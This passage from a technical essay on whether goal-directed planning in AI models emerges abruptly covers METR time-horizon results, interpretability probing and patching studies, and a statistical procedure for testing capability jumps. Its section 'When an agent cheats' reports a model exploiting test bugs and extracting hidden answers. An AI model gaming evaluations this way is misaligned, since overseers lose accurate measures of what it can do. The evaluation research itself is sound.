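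The curve can also hide a change in persistence. If an agent stopped giving up on long tasks but did no better on short ones, its success rate would fall less steeply with length. Part of that change would appear in the slope, β, and not in the horizon. A version of the method that uses one slope for every model can't show a change in slope. Nguyen and Fithian took that version as their baseline because it predicted held-out results better.

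*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original test had only 14 long tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. A developer could get those successes by training on similar tasks, even if the model improved at nothing else.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it is to recognise a jump at this end of the range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. If horizons double every 131 days, the rate METR calculated in January for models since 2023, the new model should have reached about seven and a half hours. But the 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and, according to Metavert, 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5, so both estimates are compatible with steady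 growth. Comparing the two models task by task would be more informative, since they attempted many of the same tasks and an error in a task's estimated length affects both.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-estimated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that affects every model equally wouldn't create a jump, but one that grew with task length could. Such a shift could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

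METR also plots horizons against release dates, not parameters or computation, so even a clear jump on this chart wouldn't show the effect of scale.

### The latest figures

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), leading models had nearly saturated even the expanded test. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

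METR's most recent results, from 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

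The new test also includes work that a program can't mark, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long a model can pursue a goal when success is a matter of judgement.

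### When an agent cheats

Some agents get a high score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software for running agents. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon under three rules:

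| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings, though both describe the same model and use the same set of attempts. METR considers none of the estimates a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

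Each rule distorts the measurement differently. The standard rule gives no credit to an agent that cheats on a task it could have done honestly, so the estimate may be too low. If a later model were equally able but cheated less, its horizon would jump. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the agent never did. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the results on several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length.

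The rules also measure success at different goals. An agent that looks for the hidden answer isn't pursuing the goal in its instructions, but it may be pursuing a high score very effectively. A sudden rise in cheating could therefore lower the measured horizon while the agent became more goal-directed towards an unintended goal. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so comparisons between models should at least use the same wording.

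### Ability and persistence in a single number

Even without cheating, an agent's time horizon can grow because it has become more capable or because it has become better at sticking to its goal. Suppose that at each step the agent stays on the task with probability *u*, rather than giving up or drifting, and that if it does, it gets the step right with probability *a*. Its step accuracy is then a × u, and the task length, in steps, at which it succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / (ln a + ln u).

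| Gets a step right if trying, *a* | Stays on the task, *u* | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 63 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 63 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 346 |

The first two agents both have a task length of 63 steps, although the first fails mainly by making mistakes and the second mainly by losing track of its goal. If the second agent becomes ten times less likely to make a mistake, its task length rises by only five steps. If it instead becomes ten times less likely to lose track of its goal, its task length rises to 346 steps. The first agent's task length would rise by the same amount if it became ten times less likely to make a mistake. An evaluator who saw only the task lengths couldn't tell a jump in persistence from a jump in ability.

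Success rates have the same problem because they depend on the same product. Reading transcripts of failed runs can help, but an agent that stops halfway and reports success may have given up or may wrongly believe it has finished. GD is meant to separate the two by dividing out ability, but that requires testing the agent on each part of a task, which is much harder for a week of software engineering than for stacking blocks.

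## Evidence from inside the model

An agent can produce the same output whether it has abandoned a task or wrongly classified it as finished, but its activations (the numbers a network calculates as it processes each token) may differ between the two cases. Researchers can also use activations to check directly whether a mechanism for pursuing goals formed suddenly, instead of inferring this from scores.

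### Reading a representation and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model has already selected an animal before it continues a story. They record its activations at the end of many prompts, note which animal it then mentions, and train the probe to predict the animal from the activations. If the probe does well on new prompts, the activations contain information about the animal.

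The model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but nobody would call the counting a plan. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes to match. One common intervention, patching, copies in activations from a different prompt.

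Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tried both methods on the animal task in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Their probes predicted the animal fairly well in some models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied every activation at the last token of one prompt into the other. If the model had already chosen an animal and stored the choice there, the animals should have switched. This happened less than 10 percent of the time in every model they patched. The probes may have detected the story's theme, which the model later used to choose an animal.

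Interventions can mislead too. An intervention that has no effect may have missed a second copy of the information, and one that has an effect may have pushed the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Comparing the result with a random change of similar size helps with the problem of unnatural states, but not with missed copies.

### Planning to write "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning if an internal representation of a future word or concept causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" before writing "is Austin", but that wouldn't count as backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

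The researchers' main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Only 105 of the 458 examples need "an", so a model that chooses it correctly is probably taking the next word into account. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

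To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activity as many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features represented the planned word. When they switched these features off in examples the model had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the same features by five in examples it had got wrong, the probability rose sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

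Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly by boosting the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Holding the others fixed made the effect much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through them, such as through features that promote "an".

The smaller models failed despite knowing the answer. In a second task, a model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and must continue with "there is 1". Every model could supply the right number when given the right verb, but the small ones wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do one part of the task, the subtraction, but didn't use it to choose the verb.

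### What the partial mechanisms imply

The interventions also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so at least part of the mechanism was present below 14 billion. Success on "an" rose from zero at 1.7 billion parameters to over 80 percent at 14 billion. That rise spans about two thirds of the tested range on a logarithmic axis, which is too wide to call a jump. The smallest models' scores of zero could partly come from the scoring, which records only which article the model prefers. But those models seldom had any planning features active, so the scoring probably isn't the whole explanation.

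An average that rises smoothly could still hide sudden changes for individual words. When the two mid-sized models got "an" wrong, they had far fewer planning features active than when they got it right. Perhaps they had a working mechanism for "accountant" and none for "umbrella". Each word's mechanism might then have formed abruptly, as the quantization model predicts, while the average rose smoothly. Every word's features could equally have strengthened gradually. Measuring finished models can't distinguish these possibilities, but following individual words through a model's checkpoints could.

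Results on other tasks changed differently with model size. On the verb task, the two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the 8-billion-parameter model was perfect. On a Spanish version of the article task, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60 percent of the time, and planning features were scarce. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, learning it sooner for common tasks and using different circuits for different tasks. Planning acquired this way is closer to a sum of small tendencies than to a single quantum.

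### Rhymes and the size at which planning begins

Rhyming couplets require a model to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a couplet, suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. Without interference, even the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60 percent of the time, so the 40 percent switch rate is evidence of forward planning.

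Backward planning was much weaker. If the model had built its second line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have finished that line with the new rhyme more often than it finished the original line that way. The researchers removed the last word of each line and let the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. The larger models mostly seem to start a line before selecting an ending, detect that the line is nearly over, and then look back for the rhyme. There were a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that led the model to write "in the night".

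A definition with two conditions works like an all-or-nothing score, because a model doesn't count as planning until it meets both. This may partly explain why another team found planning in much smaller models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between, for example, questions whose answer is "eye" and questions whose answer is "heart", and added it to the activations at the end of a question. In every model, this changed how often "a" or "an" appeared before the answer.

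Maar and colleagues conclude that models with 1 billion parameters or more plan. They looked for any consistent shift towards the right article, which is easier to find than reliable success. The average difference might also carry information about the article itself, whereas Hanna and Ameisen selected features that represented the noun. The choice of test therefore affects the model size at which planning seems to begin, even when both tests involve interventions.

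### Two internal measures that disagree

The clearest conflicting evidence on whether there is a jump comes from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which tested 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and compared them with probes trained on the first token of that line. The line-break probes' advantage tended to grow with model size in all three families. In Gemma, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the largest model had an advantage clearly above zero, but a small advantage would be hard to detect with 200 test couplets.

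Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. For the Gemma models, the share of completions that took the new rhyme was:

| Gemma 3 model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 37% | 1% |
| 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
| 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

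Information about the rhyme builds up steadily at the line break as models get larger, but its causal effect seems to appear suddenly. In Qwen and Llama models of every size, patching the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7 percent of completions. Patching suggests that only one of the 14 models plans at the line break, whereas a probe alone would have suggested that this planning develops gradually in Gemma and occurs in the largest models of all three families.

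The jump in the last column is a change in the route the information takes. The smaller Gemma models get the information directly from the rhyming word, while the largest copies it to the line break and uses it from there. Ma and Rui traced most of the copying to five attention heads. Size may not be the cause, because Maar and colleagues could also steer an older Gemma model with only 9 billion parameters at the line break. The result is also based on only five pairs of prompts.

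The scoring could also exaggerate the jump. Patching any single head had no measurable effect on the rhyme, but patching all five together changed it in 46 percent of completions. A component can therefore have some influence without changing the final word, and this might be true of the line break in the 12-billion-parameter model. Measuring how much patching raises the probability of the new rhyme would test for this better than counting the completions that switch.

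### Maps and plans in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues came closer to ordinary goal pursuit by studying how GPT-OSS-20B finds its way across a grid. The model chose the best available move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a fixed pattern such as moving right more often.

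The model picked up useless keys more often when doing so seemed to have no downside. Given two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of those runs, compared with 76 percent on the same grids without the key.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The decoded maps were blurred, but on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. After the model reasoned about its move, the map became harder to decode and the next move became easier to decode, perhaps because the model no longer needed as much detail about its surroundings.

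Many of the model's mistakes on the real grids were optimal moves on the decoded maps, but the maps don't predict its behaviour better than the real grids do overall. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 percent of all its moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with about 87 percent on the real grids. Judging how well the maps explain the mistakes would require knowing how often the same moves would be optimal on a map with the goal moved to a random nearby square.

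Patching changed the model's choices only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect, so it is unclear whether the model bases its choices on the maps that the probes found. Because the experiment covered only one model, it can't show whether such maps appear gradually or suddenly as models scale.

Repeating it on a series of models would bring back familiar scoring problems. A flexible probe identified about 76 percent of squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, while a linear probe managed only 39 percent. If the same information became easier to read in larger models, the linear probe's score could jump while the flexible one's barely moved. Another of the team's decoders had to predict a sequence of moves exactly. It got the first five right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for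 random guessing. This is another all-or-nothing score, so a late climb wouldn't by itself show a jump. (Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, since paths often continue in a straight line.)

### When the inside and the outside change at different times

Information can be readable inside a model well before the model uses it. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers of six sizes on tasks such as sorting and multiplication, saving up to 256 checkpoints per run. At some checkpoints, a linear probe could extract the right answer from a model that couldn't yet give it.

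Billa also found that the number of dimensions a model effectively uses for a task shrank and then recovered, always before the model succeeded on hard tasks. But the shrinkage happened within the first 1,000 or so training steps for every task, so it was bound to precede any ability that took several thousand steps to learn. It therefore couldn't be used to predict when the ability would arrive.

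*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) examines a different kind of reasoning model. It reports that an internal measure of sensitivity to content had already passed a preset threshold when the model was answering only 2.5 percent of new two-step questions correctly.

Interventions provide stronger evidence of a hidden ability. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), researchers trained image generators and asked for combinations of properties that were missing from the training data. They could get the right images consistently from about step 6,000 by altering the model's internal representations, but ordinary prompts failed until much later in training. Copying the part that processes the prompt from the finished model into an earlier checkpoint also worked. The model could already produce the images, and later training mainly connected that ability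 to the prompt. An abrupt rise in the score on ordinary prompts would therefore have shown when that connection formed, which was after the model gained the ability.

Internal jumps can also be misleading. Earlier researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful advice and found that the direction of change in its added parameters turned sharply at about the time it became broadly misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and safe financial advice while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They saw a sharp turn during the first round of harmful advice but no similar turn when they switched to safe advice, even though the share of misaligned answers then fell steeply within 40 examples. Much of that rapid fall disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the harmful ones. Neither the sharp turn nor the rapid change in answers was a reliable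 sign that the model's aims had changed.

### From a planned word to a lasting goal

Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next requires a representation that lasts for one or two tokens, but a goal has to do much more. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that goals control behaviour rationally and combine flexibly with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start stretching. Psychologists use the same idea to distinguish goals from habits. If they move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops running to the old location, this suggests that the rat was pursuing the water rather than just repeating a route.

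Nobody has shown that the word-planning features pass a test like this. The coding model in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments comes a little closer, but it keeps recomputing its sub-task from the prompt. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about their goals. Researchers would still have to decide which goal to look for, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that behavioural and internal methods share this problem.

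### What would demonstrate a jump

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. Probes could decode where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. These plans improved when the agent had extra time to think before moving. When the researchers altered the plans in levels with a short route and a long one, the agent took the long walking route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent after random changes.

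Bush and colleagues also tested checkpoints taken every million steps early in training. As the plans became easier to decode, the agent gained more from extra thinking time. However, the researchers altered plans only in the finished agent, so the earlier checkpoints show when plans could be decoded but not when the agent began to depend on them.

To demonstrate a jump, researchers would need to repeat the intervention at every checkpoint and measure its effect on a continuous scale. The checkpoints would need to be much closer together than the width of the claimed jump, as they were in the best studies of induction heads. Researchers would also need several training runs to check that the jump doesn't depend on one random seed. To show that the mechanism serves a goal, they would need to change the agent's information, or the outcome it should pursue, and check that its behaviour adapts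 across tasks it wasn't trained on.

The most direct test would compare the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. If one mechanism is responsible, disabling it in the later checkpoint should remove most of the gain on every task that improved, and transplanting it into the earlier one should produce most of that gain. If disabling it affects only a few tasks, several changes probably happened around the same time. If the transplant fails, the earlier checkpoint may lack other components the mechanism depends on.

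## A procedure for testing a curve, with a worked example

Most evaluators have a handful of finished models and a budget for running them, so they can't transplant a mechanism between checkpoints. Of the nine steps in the procedure below, steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 need no new training or access to a model's internals.

This example uses the earlier task with five components. Suppose an evaluator has models with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters and doesn't know which of two cases applies. In case A, all the components become more reliable together. In case B, one more component starts working at each size. Some tasks in case B need fewer components, and the mix of tasks gives both cases the same all-or-nothing scores of 0.0003, 0.010, 0.078, 0.328 and 1.

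### 1. State the quantity, the axis and the jump that would matter

Before looking at the curve, the tester writes down the goal, the score, the horizontal axis, and how large a rise over how narrow a range would count as a jump. Otherwise, the tester could later choose the plot on which the change looks most dramatic.

Parameter count is a good axis for models trained by the same recipe, and training compute also accounts for how long each model trained. Training steps give many points, but all from a single run. A jump plotted against release date could come from anything the developers changed between models, so it isn't evidence about scale.

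Evaluators can use loss to compare small models trained for a long time with large ones trained briefly, as Du and colleagues did. But equal loss doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on later tasks. A loss axis also compresses scale. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 3.5 times as many parameters, so a change that looks abrupt against loss may be gradual against size. A jump that appears on only one axis is therefore suspect. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* used a linear axis for training steps for this reason.

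It is best to state the size of the jump as a rise within a range of scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used an automatic measure that divides the total rise by the typical change between neighbouring models, and counted only values above 100 as emergence. Berti and colleagues object that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a value of only 8.5. The measure also depends on the number of models. Ten models whose scores rise in a straight line get a value of 9, higher than the four models with the obvious jump.

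In the example, the evaluator uses parameter count as the axis and defines a jump as a rise of at least 50 percentage points in either the success rate or a component's score within one doubling.

### 2. Keep the outputs and score them twice

To test a curve, the evaluator saves every output and scores it twice, once with an all-or-nothing rule and once with partial credit. Because both scores come from the same outputs, any difference between them comes from the scoring rule and not from random variation between runs.

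A smooth curve under one partial-credit rule doesn't show that the jump is an artifact, although people often conclude that it does. The rule may reward the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit, so token edit distance scores it as nearly right, although it is 7,000 too low. They also criticise Schaeffer and colleagues for switching to a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent can look unremarkable. If the curve changes shape under a second reasonable partial-credit rule, or when the vertical axis changes, the smoothness isn't yet a finding about the model.

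In the example, the partial-credit score rises steadily in both cases, so the late climb in the success rate is compatible with steady progress. The evaluator still can't tell whether each component improved steadily.

### 3. Work out how many trials the test needs

A model that scores zero may still be able to succeed some of the time. If it fails all *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 30 trials, that limit is 10 percent.

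The usual formula for error bars estimates the standard error as √(r(1 − r)/n), where *r* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of trials. With zero successes, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to 11 percent for 0 successes in 30 trials. The usual formula can also mislead when the observed rate is above zero. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. Error bars with no width, or with an end below zero, are a sign that someone has used this formula where it doesn't work.

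For the first four models in the example, the numbers are:

| Parameters | True success rate | Chance that 30 trials show no success | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0003 | 99% | About 9,400 |
| 4 billion | 0.010 | 73% | About 300 |
| 16 billion | 0.078 | 9% | About 40 |
| 64 billion | 0.328 | Under 0.001% | 8 |

With 30 trials each, the first two models will usually score zero. About 6 percent of the time the first three will, and the curve will then appear to rise suddenly from zero at 64 billion parameters. One success also isn't enough to measure the rate precisely. Getting the standard error down to about a third of the rate takes roughly ten successes, or about 1,000 trials at 4 billion parameters.

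If no realistic number of attempts would produce a success, the evaluator can still set an upper limit on the success rate. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes a rule in which the evaluator chooses the lowest rate that would matter, then stops testing after enough consecutive failures to put the true rate below it. The evaluator can then report that the rate is below 1 percent, for example, but not that it is zero.

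These numbers assume that every trial is independent, which repeated attempts at similar tasks are not. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 maths problems generated from templates. When each problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one selection to the next. When the problems came from only ten templates, the figure was 9.2 points. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

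1 + (V − 1)ρ

where *V* is the number of trials from each source and ρ is how strongly results from the same source agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for perfectly. Qiu measured a ρ of 0.74 for the templates. If an evaluator made 30 attempts at each of ten tasks and they agreed that strongly, the 300 trials would be worth only about 13 independent ones. In case B, repeated attempts at a task always have the same result, so they would be worth ten.

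Results from older models can show how much to correct for related tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, tasks from the same code repository were only weakly related, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as precise an estimate as 26 chosen at random. Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict this loss of precision to within 3 percent for a typical new system.

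Sampling until the model succeeds, as Hu and colleagues did, can bias the estimated success rate. If an evaluator stops at the first success, after *K* attempts, and reports 1/*K*, a true rate of 1 percent will come out as 4.7 percent on average, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. Stopping at the second success and reporting 1/(*K* − 1) removes this bias. Hu and colleagues also restrict their method to tasks on which guessing practically never works. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and more sampling can't separate small gains from luck without a correspondingly large number of questions.

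### 4. Add models or checkpoints where the curve is steep

When most of a rise falls between two neighbouring models, its true width is unknown. Adding a model between those two in size is then more informative than adding the next larger model, which is how developers tend to extend a series.

The best size for a new model is the geometric midpoint of the gap, which halves the gap on a logarithmic axis. Between 64 and 256 billion parameters, that is 128 billion. One extra model narrows the gap from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2, a second narrows it to 1.4 and a third to 1.2. Checkpoints from a single run cost much less than new models, but they can't show how suddenly the change occurs as model size increases.

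In the example, the 128-billion-parameter model would score 0.59 in case A if its components each worked 90 percent of the time. In case B it would score either 0.33 or 1, depending on whether it had the last component. Testing enough extra models would therefore show scores rising in steps in case B. But training those models is expensive, and the test works only because there are so few components. With a thousand small ones, the steps would be too small to see.

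### 5. Split the results by item and by component

This step separates case A from case B, using models the evaluator already has. At 4 billion parameters, every component in case A works 40 percent of the time, while in case B two components always work and three never do. If the evaluator tests each component five times, for 25 trials in total, each component in case B gives five identical results. In case A, the chance that all five components do this is about 1 in 190,000. With the all-or-nothing score, the evaluator needs about 300 trials at the same size to see even one success, and the score is the same in both cases.

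The five trials should repeat the same item. If tracking always works on 40 percent of items and never on the rest, trials on five different items would give mixed results and look like case A. The evaluator should also check the component scores against success on whole tasks, in case the agent has found a shortcut.

Splitting by item can also improve forecasts, because easy questions may reach their ceiling while hard ones are still near zero. Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each HumanEval question and got a nearly exact forecast of 5.99 percent. A single curve fitted to the average predicted 6.55 percent. The separate curves were closer in three of their four comparisons, all except naming films from emoji.

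The danger in splitting is that some of the many resulting curves will look steep by chance. The rule that Kangaslahti and colleagues use to date breakthroughs doesn't guard against this, since it picks a point on every curve, namely the time *t* that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where *f* is the curve and Δ is the interval between measurements. For scores of 10, 20, 31 and 41, the rule puts the breakthrough at 20, where the gain per interval increases from 10 points to 11. Evaluators should therefore report how large the acceleration is as well as where it occurs. They should also pick out steep curves using half the items and test them on the other half. A chance jump will usually shrink or move.

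### 6. Repeat the training with different seeds

Variation between training runs can produce a jump by itself. Suppose each run either learns a skill or doesn't, and the share of runs that learn it rises steadily across five model sizes, from 10 percent to 30, 50, 70 and 90. An evaluator with one run at each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it.

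Using the same seed at every size does not remove the effect of chance because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, one seed gives unrelated starting parameters to networks of different sizes. They trained 250 small models at each size to count, then drew a separate scaling curve for each seed. Some of these curves were nearly straight and others jumped. A curve may rise, fall and rise again because successive runs landed in different groups.

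Averaging over seeds can hide the groups, so it is important to look at the full distribution of scores. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions and tested whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule or a shortcut based on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some learned the shortcut and scored 0. A reader who saw only a rise in the average could wrongly conclude that every model had become somewhat better at grammar.

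The number of runs needed to see both groups depends on how evenly the runs split. If half succeed, there is a 3 percent chance that six runs will all land in the same group. If one in five succeeds, it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent, and few developers would train a large model 14 times. *PolyPythias* (2025) is somewhat reassuring. It added nine training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. Large differences between seeds may be confined to particular skills. An evaluator with one run per size should say that the result could depend on the seed.

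Steps 5 and 6 have to be done together. Suppose that in case B the components appear in a different order in each run. At 4 billion parameters, each component then works in 40 percent of runs, so its average across runs is 0.4, the same as in case A. Averaging over seeds before looking at the components would make five sudden changes look like five smooth curves, so each run needs its own component scores.

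### 7. Compare smooth and broken fits on held-out points

If the evaluator has enough models, the next question is whether a curve with a break predicts the data better than a smooth one. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that joins several power laws. With one break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c_0) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c_1 f)

where *y* is the score, *x* is scale, *d* is the location of the break, c_1 is the change in slope and *f* is how gradual the change is. The other constants set the overall level and the initial slope. On logarithmic axes, the middle 80 percent of the change in slope spans about 1.9*f* factors of ten. A break that fits within one doubling therefore has an *f* of about 0.16 or less, which connects the fit to the jump size chosen in step 1.

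A broken curve that fits the data closely is poor evidence of a break. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges that its formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, although a few breaks are often enough in practice. The result also depends on which smooth curve is used for comparison. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), the simplest power laws have no inflection point, yet many real curves start flat and only gradually begin to follow a power law. A broken curve will fit such data better than a simple power law even if nothing sudden happened.

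For an all-or-nothing score, the smooth alternative is often the straight line that Hu and colleagues used, with log(−log(score)) plotted against log N. Case A shows that this test isn't sufficient either. Its first four scores give values of 2.09, 1.52, 0.94 and 0.11, which curve downwards. Hu and colleagues would call this accelerated emergence, although each component improves by the same 0.2 every time. A poor fit rules out only one smooth formula, so evaluators should try several before concluding there is a break.

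The fairest comparison uses points that neither curve was fitted to. The evaluator should hold out some models on each side of the suspected break, since no formula can locate a break from data that all lie before it. If adding a break improves the fit to the other points but makes the held-out predictions worse, the formula is fitting noise. The five models in the example are too few for this test, because a curve with one break has six adjustable constants.

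### 8. Check against an internal measure

Berti and colleagues prefer definitions of emergence that require a new internal mechanism. They ask whether the mechanism grows in step with the ability, whether altering it changes the behaviour, and whether it explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. No one has asked these questions about most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

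Evaluators should pick the internal measure before seeing when it changes, because a model has thousands of features and at least one will nearly always have changed around the time of the jump. They should also check whether the measure changes at that time on unrelated tasks. If it does, it is probably tracking a general stage of training.

An intervention allows a more precise prediction. If tracking was the fourth component to appear in case B, disabling it in the 64-billion-parameter model should lower the success rate from 0.328 to 0.078, the score of the next smaller model.

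### 9. Report a bound on the jump

"Emergent" or "not emergent" is a poor conclusion because it leaves out the cut-off and the gaps between models. If adding one model or moving the cut-off slightly would reverse the verdict, a range describes the result more accurately.

Suppose that in case B the tracking component fails all 30 trials at 16 billion parameters and passes all 30 at 64 billion. Its true success rate is then probably below 10 percent at the smaller size and above 90 percent at the larger one, so it rose by at least 80 points over two doublings in size. If the component never got worse in between, at least one doubling contained a rise of 40 points, just short of the 50 that the evaluator chose in step 1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model would show whether either doubling contained a 50-point rise. If that model also failed or passed every trial, the whole 80 points would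 lie within one doubling.

Case A also lets the evaluator set an upper limit on the size of any jump. With 300 trials of each component at each size, a measured rise from 0.4 to 0.6 has a 95 percent margin of about 8 points. Covering all 20 comparisons at once (five components across four gaps) widens the margin to about 12 points, so no component gained more than about 32 points between neighbouring sizes. If no component got worse at any point between those sizes, the evaluator can rule out a 50-point jump in any component over the range tested, though only for these training runs.

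### Confounds between models

The example assumes that the models differ only in size. Real models usually differ in post-training too (the training that follows the text-prediction stage), and evaluators may test them with different prompts and tools. Any of these differences can make a score jump.

Whether a jump appears can depend on the prompt. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. Berti and colleagues also cite Sun and Wang, who compared thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found significant differences between models with and without post-training, but no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve benchmarks. However, pooling models from so many developers could hide jumps that occur at different sizes in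 different families.

The best control is to change one thing at a time. Suppose an older agent completes 10 percent of tasks and a newer one completes 50 percent with better tools. If the older agent reaches 40 percent with the new tools, only 10 points of the 40-point rise can be attributed to the newer model.

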